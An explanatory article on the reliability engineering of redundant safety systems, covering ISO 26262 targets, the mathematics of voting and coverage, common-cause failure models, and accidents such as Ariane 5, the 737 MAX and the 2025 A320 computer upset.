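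### Road vehicles and split requirements

Carmakers use ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), a standard derived from IEC 61508. It assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. A driverless car has no driver to prevent the harm, so the same hazard may receive a higher level.

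For ASIL D, the highest grade, the rate at which random hardware faults cause the hazard must be below 10 FIT. The standard also requires a single-point fault metric of at least 99 per cent, so no more than 1 per cent of the hardware's failure rate may come from faults that can cause the hazard on their own. The latent-fault metric must be at least 90 per cent, so no more than 10 per cent of the remaining failure rate may come from faults that stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous. In a brake controller with a total failure rate of 500 FIT, faults that can cause the hazard directly could account for up to 5 FIT, and hidden faults for up to 49.5 FIT.

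ISO 26262 tolerates a small rate of single faults that defeat the safety function, whereas the aircraft rules require designers to assume that such a fault will happen. A car that meets ASIL D might therefore not satisfy an aviation regulator, even if its total failure rate were low enough.

ISO 26262 also lets designers split a requirement between two independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one C and one A. For example, if two separately developed controllers can each stop the car, each team can follow the less demanding process for ASIL B, because the car would lose its brakes only if both controllers contained a dangerous mistake.

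The split doesn't relax the hardware targets, so the two controllers together must still meet the 10 FIT limit and both percentages. The designer must also show that the controllers are sufficiently independent, which rules out two copies of the same program. Even with separate programs, replacing one D with two Bs is based on engineering judgement and not calculated from measured error rates.

### From the whole car to one braking channel

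The example of a driverless car with two braking channels shows how to derive a target for a single channel from a target for the whole vehicle. The vehicle target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which the EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems includes as an indicative criterion. The example's other assumptions are invented.

| What the limit covers | Assumption | Limit per hour |
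|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | The EU's indicative figure | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deaths from hardware faults | A tenth of the total | 10⁻⁸ |
| Deaths from loss of braking | One of ten failure conditions with equal shares | 10⁻⁹ |
| Loss of braking | One loss in ten kills someone | 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |
| Loss of both channels | Half the budget, with the rest for parts that both channels need | 5 × 10⁻⁹ (5 FIT) |
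| Failure of one channel | One failure in 100 also disables the other channel | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (500 FIT) |

The last step divides 5 FIT by 0.01. Two independent failures within the same hour add almost nothing, because 5 × 10⁻⁷ squared is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

Each channel is a chain of parts that must all work. The equipment maker Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* gives the chain's dangerous failure rate as the sum of the parts' rates. The designer might therefore allow 100 FIT for the sensor, 200 for the controller, 150 for the actuator and 50 for wiring and connectors.

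With a single channel, the same parts would have to share 5 FIT, so the second channel raises each part's allowed failure rate a hundredfold. That benefit depends on the assumed fraction of failures that disable both channels. If it were one in 20, the limit for each channel would fall from 500 FIT to 100. The result therefore looks more precise than its assumptions justify, as with aviation's hundred failure conditions.

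### Air taxis, drones and human drivers

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that EASA applies the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour to air taxis in its "Enhanced" category, which covers flights over congested areas. An air taxi may carry only a few passengers, but it also puts people on the ground at risk without their consent.

Because small drones carry no one, the main concern for most of them is the safety of people on the ground and in other aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed a risk assessment method with a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The reliability this requires depends on where the drone flies, so restricting its route can substitute for a redundant computer. If one crash in a hundred would kill someone, the drone can crash no more than once in 10,000 hours. Over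 empty farmland, where perhaps one crash in 10,000 would be fatal, it could crash once every hundred hours and still meet the target.

For driverless cars, the usual benchmark is a human driver. In 2023, US roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or four times the EU's indicative figure.

The 10⁻⁹ figure covers one failure condition out of about a hundred, while the road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunkenness, speeding and bad weather. The two figures therefore don't show that aviation's target is 400 times stricter. A closer comparison for the road figure is the one severe accident per million flight hours that the Concorde calculation started from, though an airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

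"Better than a human driver" also does not specify which human. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard by requiring safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The comparison must also cover similar roads, because a car that stays on motorways avoids many of the dangers human drivers meet in cities.

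An average can also hide how harm is distributed. A fleet might protect its passengers well enough to beat the human death rate while being more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers are. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once, whereas Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. If stalled cars blocked an ambulance, deaths per mile would include the harm only if someone died and investigators traced the death to the cars.

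### When nothing has broken

Waymo's cars blocked streets that day without any hardware fault. There is also no hardware fault when low sun dazzles a working camera, or when a correctly running neural network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. The 10 FIT calculation counts only failed parts, so even a network that missed one pedestrian in every thousand would add nothing to it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for situations in which the system's design is inadequate or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. They then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and use simulation and road tests to search for dangerous situations they hadn't anticipated. The standard doesn't prescribe a failure rate, so developers must set their own criterion for acceptable risk and show with evidence that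 the car meets it. They may choose a number, such as a crash rate, but they may not be able to demonstrate a very low one by testing.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies a similar approach to AI components in road vehicles. Developers must specify what the training and test data need to cover, look for gaps between those data and real roads, and document why the remaining errors are acceptable. They must also keep checking after release, because roads and traffic change, and a network that tested well may encounter situations missing from its test data.

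## How is the gain from redundancy calculated?

Once a designer has a target, such as 500 FIT for one braking channel, she needs to know whether an arrangement of units meets it. Manufacturers can run light bulbs and batteries until they fail, but a computer that is allowed to fail only once in ten million missions would take too long to test this way. *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Butler and Johnson, 1995) describes how engineers instead build a mathematical model of the system, measure or estimate the failure rates that go into it, and calculate the system's reliability. The calculations below assume that units fail independently. Engineers correct for shared causes of failure separately, with a number called the beta factor.

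### Counting the combinations that work

Take a system of n identical units that works as long as at least k of them do. Each unit has a probability R of surviving the mission. The probability that a particular set of i units survives while the others fail is Rⁱ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and there are C(n, i) ways to choose that set. Adding up all the acceptable cases gives the k-out-of-n formula:

R_system = Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n.

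Triple modular redundancy is a 2-out-of-3 system. All three units survive with probability R³, and exactly two survive with probability 3R²(1 − R), so

R_TMR = 3R² − 2R³.

The SIFT team estimated that each of its main processors would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the probability that a given processor fails during a ten-hour flight is about 10⁻³. A system of three processors with a voter fails if two of the processors fail. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁶, so the system fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

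TMR is better than a single unit only when 3R² − 2R³ is greater than R, which simplifies to (2R − 1)(1 − R) > 0. R must therefore be more than 0.5. If each unit is more likely to fail than to survive, a majority of three is even more likely to fail. The same threshold applies when language models vote on a yes-or-no question, provided their errors are independent.

In theory, adding voting units always improves reliability when R is above 0.5. With the same processors and flight, a 3-out-of-5 system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ and a 4-out-of-7 system with about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Butler and Johnson warn that these figures leave out the effects of voting itself. A hardware voter for many units adds parts that can fail, and a software vote takes processor time, so a critical task may miss its deadline.

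The formula pessimistically counts any two faulty computers out of three as a system failure, even though the voter might mask both faults if their errors occur at different moments or in different data. Estimating how often that happens would require detailed knowledge of the software, so Butler and Johnson recommend keeping the pessimistic assumption for life-critical systems.

### Mission time and mean life

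TMR gives a large benefit on short missions and none on very long ones. For computers that fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the probabilities of failure without repair are:

| Mission length | One computer | TMR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 hours | 63% | 69% |

The two are equal when R falls to 0.5, after about 0.69/λ, or 6,900 hours. After that, the single computer is more likely to still be working.

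TMR also has a shorter mean life than a single unit, which lasts 1/λ on average, or 10,000 hours. With three units running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average, and the second, which ends the mission, comes 1/(2λ) later. The total is 5/(6λ), or about 8,300 hours. Comparing only mean lives would therefore favor the single computer, even though it is more than 300 times as likely to fail on a ten-hour flight. TMR suits short missions, or systems in which someone replaces a failed unit before a second one fails.

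### The voter's own failures

If all three outputs pass through one voter, the system works only when the voter does. Its reliability is then R_V(3R² − 2R³), where R_V is the voter's own reliability. For short missions the probability of failure is roughly

3(λt)² + λ_V t,

where λ_V is the voter's failure rate. A simple voter at 100 FIT adds 10⁻⁶ on a ten-hour flight, raising the total from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. On a one-hour flight, the computers contribute only 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the voter 10⁻⁷, so the voter becomes the main risk.

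Giving each computer its own voter almost removes this risk, as long as the three outputs don't then pass through another single part. A voter failure disables only one of the three channels. Each channel's failure rate rises by a tenth of one per cent, which adds only 6 × 10⁻⁹ to the probability of system failure over the ten-hour flight.

Designers can also vote inside the computer. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk examined two-out-of-three voting at this level, including the effect of imperfect voting circuits, and compared their formulas with a simulation in which components failed at random. If each computer has m equal parts with a vote after each, two failures cause the system to fail only when they hit the same part, so the first term falls to 3(λt)²/m. However, the design then needs m voters, which can also fail. With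 single voters of 10 FIT each, dividing the computer into five parts reduces the probability of failure from 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but dividing it into 30 parts raises it back to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

### Following the system from state to state

The k-out-of-n formula works when only the number of failed units matters. If the system can repair or remove failed units, the order and timing of events matter too. Engineers then use a Markov model, which lists the states the system can be in and the rate at which it moves from each state to the next. Those rates depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

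For TMR, the first state has three working computers. Any of them can fail, so the system leaves this state at a rate of 3λ. The second state has two working computers, and the system moves from it to the third state, failure, at a rate of 2λ. For a short mission, the probability of reaching failure is about 3λ × 2λ × t²/2, where we divide by two because the second failure has to come after the first. This equals 3(λt)², as before.

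Repair adds a transition from the second state back to the first. If mechanics replace a failed computer in ten hours on average while the system keeps running, the chance that another computer fails before they finish is about 0.2 per cent. Repair therefore raises the system's mean life from about 8,300 hours to about 1.7 million.

The model for SIFT, which moves a failed processor's tasks elsewhere, has more states. Wensley and colleagues described each state by how many processors have failed, how many of those failures the system has detected, and how many it has handled. The system can fail because it runs out of healthy processors or because a second processor fails while it is still reassigning the first one's tasks.

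For a given number of processors, the probability of system failure depends heavily on how long this reassignment takes. Butler and Johnson modelled a six-processor SIFT with a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for each processor. The probability of system failure was about 10⁻¹¹ when reassignment took 0.36 seconds on average, and about a hundred times higher, 10⁻⁹, when it took six minutes.

### Coverage

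Recovery can also fail completely. Coverage, written c, is the probability that the system detects and correctly handles a fault once it has occurred. Engineers also use the word for the share of faults that a test detects, which can be higher than c because the system may detect a fault but fail to switch away from it. Butler and Johnson avoid the term because it has so many competing definitions.

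Consider an aircraft with two computers, either of which can fly it alone. Each fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the flight lasts ten hours, and any fault that the system mishandles is fatal. The Markov model has three states:

- **Both computers work.** Faults occur at a rate of 2λ. A fraction c of them lead to the next state, and the remaining 1 − c lead straight to failure.
- **One computer works.** Nothing can replace it, so the system fails at a rate of λ.
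- **The system has failed.**

The probability of failure is approximately

P₂ = 2(1 − c)λt + c(λt)².

The first term is the risk of mishandling the first fault, and the second is the risk of losing both computers one after the other. With three computers, the same reasoning gives

P₃ = 3(1 − c)λt + 3c(1 − c)(λt)² + c²(λt)³.

| Coverage | Two computers | Three computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
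| 0.9999 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.999 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.99 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a coverage of 0.99, adding the third computer makes the aircraft less safe. It almost eliminates the one-in-a-million risk of all the computers failing, but the third computer can also develop faults, and the system mishandles one in a hundred of them, which adds a risk of ten in a million.

In this model, a second computer helps only if the coverage c is above about 0.5. A third helps only if the share of faults that the system mishandles (1 − c) is smaller than the chance that a given computer fails during the flight (λt), which here requires a coverage above 0.999. A fourth helps only if 1 − c is below about (λt)², which requires a coverage above 0.999999. The number of computers worth having therefore depends on how well the system detects faults and recovers from them.

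This agrees with more general results. *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems* notes that systems can have enough spares that they seldom run out, so most failures come from faults that the system doesn't correctly detect, isolate or switch away from. Myers (2008), in *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems*, calculated the best number of units over a wide range of realistic coverage values. The best number was two when each unit had its own coverage, as in the example, and four when the system chose among units mainly by voting.

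Voting allows more units because an undetected fault need not be fatal. Butler and Johnson model four voting computers that remove a failed one when they identify it. If they don't identify it, the healthy computers still outvote it, but the system has less protection against the next fault. If the system detects 99 per cent of faults and takes 36 seconds to remove a failed computer, its failure probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the same failure rate and flight as in the example. The two-computer system in the example, with a coverage of 0.99, is about 300 times as likely to fail.

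The gain from redundancy depends on no single fault being able to defeat the vote. For five voting computers that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, Butler and Johnson calculated a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ if no single fault could bring down the system. If some faults could, they would have to make up fewer than two in a million of all faults to keep the probability below 10⁻⁹. Butler and Johnson considered it impractical to measure such a small share and advised designing those faults out.

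Imperfect detection also affects whether a system should keep a unit in service after a temporary fault. Doing so preserves redundancy, but if the fault is still there, the unit may produce a wrong output that the system doesn't detect. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, found that unless detection is nearly perfect, this risk can outweigh the benefit. A design that returns its computers to service, as Orion's does, therefore needs very good error detection.

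### Faults that stay hidden

A latent fault is one that has occurred but gone unnoticed, often because it is in a part the system rarely uses. A driverless car's backup brake, for example, might fail months before the car needs it, and only a test would reveal the failure.

Suppose the backup brake develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a workshop tests it every 1,000 hours of operation. The chance that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to 1 per cent just before the next. On average, it is unavailable for a fraction λT/2 of the time, where T is the interval between tests, which gives 0.5 per cent. If the main brakes also fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the car loses both at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A self-test every ten hours would reduce this rate a hundredfold, to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, without adding another brake.

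That assumes the test finds every fault. The 61508 Association treats faults that no test can find as a separate category. Only replacing the part removes them. If the self-test misses a tenth of the hidden faults and the brake stays in the car for 20,000 hours, those faults alone make the brake unavailable 1 per cent of the time on average. The brake with the ten-hour self-test would then be unavailable more of the time than one with a complete test every 1,000 hours.

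With two backup brakes, the timing of the tests also matters. If the workshop tests both together, their probabilities of having failed peak at the same time, just before the next test. The average probability that both have failed is then λ²T²/3, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is a third higher than the product of the two brakes' separate averages. Testing them alternately, 500 hours apart, lowers the average probability that both have failed to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

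### Fault trees

A fault tree helps engineers find which combinations of failures matter most. They begin with the event they want to prevent and work backwards to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. If the causes are independent and their probabilities are small, engineers add the probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate.

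Suppose a car has two braking channels, A and B, each with a controller and an actuator, and one power supply for both. The car loses its brakes if the power supply fails or if both channels fail. A channel fails if its controller or its actuator fails.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event and contains nothing unnecessary. Losing the power supply and controller A would stop the car's brakes from working, but this isn't a minimal cut set because losing the power supply is enough by itself. The car has five. If each controller and actuator has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a trip, and the power supply a one in a million chance, their probabilities are:

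| Minimal cut set | Probability per trip |
|---|---|
| Power supply | 10⁻⁶ |
| Controller A and controller B | 10⁻⁸ |
| Controller A and actuator B | 10⁻⁸ |
| Actuator A and controller B | 10⁻⁸ |
| Actuator A and actuator B | 10⁻⁸ |

The total is 1.04 × 10⁻⁶, and the power supply accounts for 96 per cent of it. A third braking channel on the same supply would hardly change the total, but a second, independent power supply would reduce it by a factor of about 26.

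The result depends on how accurately the fault tree represents the system. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) includes a tree for a mid-air collision between two drones in a swarm. They collide only if they are on a collision course, the swarm's planning software fails to separate them, and each drone's reactive avoidance also fails. In the proposed design, both the planning and the avoidance software run on a single-channel mission computer. If that computer fails, a drone could lose both protections at once, so the computer should appear in the tree as a shared cause. A separate safety monitor is meant to detect the failure and make the drone return home or land. This reduces the danger, but how much depends on the monitor's coverage.

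Ordinary fault trees also can't represent repair, temporary faults or failures whose effect depends on their order. Butler and Johnson recommend fault trees wherever these don't matter, because fault trees are easier to solve than Markov models.

### Where the numbers come from

Engineers usually estimate a computer's failure rate by adding up the rates of its parts, which they take from handbooks or from records of similar equipment in use. Wensley and colleagues obtained SIFT's figure of 10⁻⁴ per hour by counting active components. According to the 61508 Association, the rates in industrial databases are often too high for this purpose because they include failures not caused by random hardware faults. Using these rates makes a design look less safe than it is. The threefold variation between installations can make a design look either more or less safe than it is.

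Coverage is harder to estimate because it depends on how a particular system responds to faults. The main method is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults and count how many the system handles. They can also measure how long recovery takes. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test system for driving software. It flips chosen bits in processor and graphics chip registers and lets the errors spread through later calculations. It can also delay sensor data and simulate misaligned sensors.

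Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) say in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* that testing every possible fault in a complex car chip would be too expensive. They propose using machine learning to choose each new fault by how much it is likely to add to the coverage shown so far. This might find weaknesses sooner, but the share of chosen faults that the system handles would not be an estimate of c. Estimating c requires a sample in which each type of fault appears as often as it does in service, or a correction for the difference.

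Leaving a rare type of fault out of the test sample can cause a large error in the predicted failure probability. Suppose 99 per cent of real faults are flipped bits in memory, of which the system handles 99.99 per cent, and the rest are clock faults, of which it handles only 90 per cent. True coverage is then about 0.9989, but a test that injected only memory faults would give 0.9999. In the earlier example, a designer relying on that test would add a third computer and expect a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The actual probability would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, slightly worse than with two computers.

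Even a representative sample has to be large. If the system handles all N injected faults, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that coverage exceeds c only when c^N is below 0.05. Showing this for a coverage of 0.9991 takes about 3,300 faults, and for the 0.999998 in Butler and Johnson's five-computer example it takes about 1.5 million.

### How uncertainty carries through

The figure of 0.9991 comes from Giacomossi and colleagues, who wanted to keep uncontrolled crashes of a single drone below 10⁻⁷ per hour. In their model the crash rate is approximately

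λ_FC(1 − C) + λ_M,

where λ_FC is the flight computer's failure rate, C is the safety monitor's coverage and λ_M is the rate of dangerous failures in the monitor itself. They assumed 10⁻⁴ per hour for the computer and 10⁻⁸ for the monitor, so C has to exceed 0.9991. If the computer failed ten times as often, C would have to exceed 0.99991. If it failed a tenth as often, 0.991 would be enough. None of these values is a measurement, so the calculation sets a requirement for the monitor and doesn't show that any monitor meets it. One that achieved 0.998 would allow about twice the permitted rate of crashes.

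Uncertainties in several inputs can combine. If the failure rate for the aircraft with two computers could be up to a factor of three above or below 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the coverage could be from 0.98 to 0.995, the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight lies between about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Reporting only the central estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ would hide this roughly 40-fold range.

Sometimes the decision is clear despite the uncertainty. Throughout that range, a third computer would do more harm than good. It would help only if the failure rate were at its highest and coverage were better than about 0.997, which is outside the range. If coverage could be anywhere from 0.998 to 0.9998, the decision would be unclear even with the failure rate known exactly. The third computer would raise the failure probability from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ at the lowest coverage, but cut it from 1.4 × 10⁻⁶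 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ at the highest. The designer would then learn more from further fault injection than from refining the failure rate.

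## Why do redundant systems still fail?

Most failures of well-designed redundant systems are common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several channels at once. The cause may be a shared part such as a power supply, a software mistake present in every channel, an error by a mechanic who services them all, or weather that reaches them all. Multiplying the channels' separate failure probabilities does not account for such causes.

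### The beta factor

The simplest correction is the beta factor, written β. It is the share of a channel's failures that the engineer assumes will strike the other channels too. Suppose a car has two braking channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands, and β is 5 per cent. If Q is the probability that one channel fails, the probability that both fail is

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

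The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Without shared causes, the result would be 10⁻⁶, about 50 times lower.

| Channels | All failures independent | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The third channel removes only the last 10⁻⁶ of the failure probability, and the shared 5 × 10⁻⁵ remains. Adding channels can never make the system more than 1/β times as reliable as a single channel, which is 20 times here. Reducing β to 1 per cent would lower the failure probability of two channels to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which no number of extra channels could achieve at 5 per cent. A third channel starts to matter when β is about as small as Q. At a β of 0.1 per cent, it would halve the total failure probability.

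In the formula, shared failures are also proportional to the channels' own failure rate, so channels that fail a tenth as often are predicted to have a tenth as many shared failures. That is plausible when the shared cause is heat or vibration, which better parts may withstand, but not when it is a power cut.

### How engineers choose β

IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β, the fraction of a channel's failures that have a cause shared with other channels. The designer scores points for measures such as separating the channels, using different technologies, controlling the environment and training the maintenance staff. The total gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for computers and other logic units, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and actuators. The points reflect engineering judgement, so two careful assessors can reach different values for the same design. ISO 26262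 requires designers to analyse shared causes but not to quantify them.

β can also be estimated from field data, but records contain few shared failures. Suppose a company has records of 100 channel failures, five of which also struck the second channel. The best estimate of β is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11 per cent. For the two braking channels, the probability that both fail could then range from 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. At one channel failure per 1,000 demands, even this small sample takes about 100,000 demands to collect.

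Deciding which failures count as shared also takes judgement, because two corroded valves found at the same inspection may have failed from the same cause or from separate ones. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed maintenance records from oil and gas plants in 2015 and recommended treating roughly 10 to 20 per cent of failures as shared for several kinds of valve and detector. Those values are at or above the top of the checklist's range, which suggests that designers who rely on the checklist may be too optimistic.

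Finer models drop the assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel. The multiple Greek letter model, which nuclear engineers developed, adds γ, the fraction of shared failures that reach a third channel, and δ, the fraction of those that also reach a fourth. Suppose three in ten of the events that disable two braking channels would also disable a third. Adding the third channel would then cut the failure probability from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a worthwhile gain that the plain beta factor model leaves out. IEC 61508 similarly halves β for three channels when any one of them is enough. But each extra number describes a rarer event than the last, so engineers have even less data to estimate it from.

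### Four engines in one cloud of ash

On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash clogged all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean, and all four failed within minutes. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had glided out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed at Jakarta. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about redundancy, the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

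Redundant systems can still fail when a single cause disables all the redundant parts. In 1989, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a KLM 747 over Alaska. If each engine failed independently on one flight in 10,000, the probability of all four failing on the same flight would be 10⁻¹⁶. At 40 million flights a year, that is one event in 250 million years.

A fifth engine or more reliable engines would not have helped, because all the engines were taking in the same ash-filled air. Airlines now rely on a network of centres that track ash clouds so that crews can fly around them.

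### The same software in both units

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical units for measuring its position and motion, one active and one running as a hot spare. Software in both units converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed number. The value was too large to fit, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. According to the official inquiry board, the spare shut down first, so the main computer could not switch to it when the active unit failed.

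The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the value had always fitted. The routine that needed the conversion served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

The inquiry board also criticised how the units responded to the error. Their designers had expected such errors to come from random hardware faults, where the right response is to shut down and let the spare take over. Because this fault was systematic, the same rule shut down both units. The board noted that they could have kept supplying their best estimates. Instead, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

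### Bad data that passed the vote

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising over the Indian Ocean suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had begun sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers treated the spikes as a sign of an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. The Australian investigators, quoted in SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, blamed the combination of this failure and "a design limitation" in the flight computers' software.

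To guard against spikes, the computers compared each unit's value with the middle value of the three. When one differed too much, they ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present just as that period ended, the computers accepted it.

A simple middle-value vote would have rejected both spikes, because the other two air data units gave correct values throughout. The designers had used a more complex method, and the faulty unit happened to produce the one pattern that this method failed to reject.

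Designers can also guess wrongly about how a part will fail. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched up without a command after an accelerometer failed. Its designers had provided a backup, but according to Downer, they had assumed a failed accelerometer would output zero volts. This one output a high voltage, which the computer handled incorrectly.

### A function that relied on one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which automatically moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the first aircraft, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

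The aircraft had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have exposed the fault. The Indonesian investigators of the first crash traced Boeing's choice to have MCAS use only one sensor to its safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic therefore did not require MCAS to use a second sensor. Boeing was relying on the crew as the backup, but the crew faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

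Boeing's revised software uses the two sensors as a self-checking pair and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The software can't identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

### A software update and a flipped bit

The JetBlue A320 that pitched down on 30 October 2025 had two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. The airline blamed the second one and replaced it, according to a fault report that AeroInside reproduces. On 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) identified the ELAC B computer running the L104 software standard as vulnerable to solar flares. Airlines had to return both computers to the previous standard, L103+, which took about three hours of work per aircraft.

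European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. The directives required the change before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these types on the US register might need the change. By early December, fewer than 100 of the affected aircraft were left to modify (Airbus, 2025).

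The cause remains uncertain despite the speed of that response. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency directive in July 2026, still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". The US investigators released a preliminary report in January 2026. A late-August copy of their record in NTSB Reports listed the investigation as ongoing, with no probable cause, and no final report appears to have followed.

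The Sun's role is also in doubt. According to SIDC, a space-weather centre in Belgium, no burst of solar protons was under way that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is the more likely cause. Asianet Newsable reported that Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, also considered solar radiation levels that day normal and far too low to affect the aircraft. Either kind of particle can flip a bit, but the difference matters for estimating risk because strong solar storms are occasional, whereas cosmic rays arrive all the time and put a vulnerable computer at risk on every flight.

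SIDC describes how Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and concluded that a radiation upset was responsible after ruling out the others. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on the list of causes being complete.

It is also unclear how new software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) could see only one obvious way, which was to remove code that had made the earlier version resilient. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an avionics software engineer, suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude and usually go unnoticed because the other channels mask them. He guesses that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked its own protection for critical data. For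 the A380's landing gear, by contrast, he and his colleagues stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that the software could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

Neither Airbus nor the investigators have confirmed his guess. The update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Thales, which makes the computer, told the Reuters reporter Hepher that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. If Airbus's finding is right, a safety improvement made the computer less tolerant of radiation, while the hardware and its calculated failure rates stayed the same. A manufacturer therefore has to recheck the redundancy after each software change, even one that seems unrelated to hardware faults.

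### Can anyone test independence?

These cases support Downer's broader argument that redundancy calculations rest on judgements about independence that nobody can test. Multiplication lets engineers claim a very low failure rate for a pair of units after testing only one. To check directly that the two fail independently, they would have to run the pair until both units failed together often enough to measure the rate. That would take as long as testing the whole system to the same level, which they used multiplication to avoid.

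Building redundant units differently makes them more likely to fail independently, but doesn't prove that they will. Engineers have to decide which differences matter, such as whether both units may use the same gauge of wire, or even whether both may use electricity. Separate teams with similar training and the same specification may produce similar designs, and they tend to share assumptions about normal conditions. For example, a 20-pound swan threatens two engines of quite different design if both were built to withstand swallowing a 4-pound bird.

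Independence between the units may not be enough either, because one failure can damage other parts. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent. With four, losing every engine becomes very unlikely, but twice as many engines can explode, so the chance of disaster rises to 3.9 per cent. Imperfect coverage has the same effect. Downer reports that Boeing used this reasoning, with far lower probabilities, to argue that the 777 was safer with two engines.

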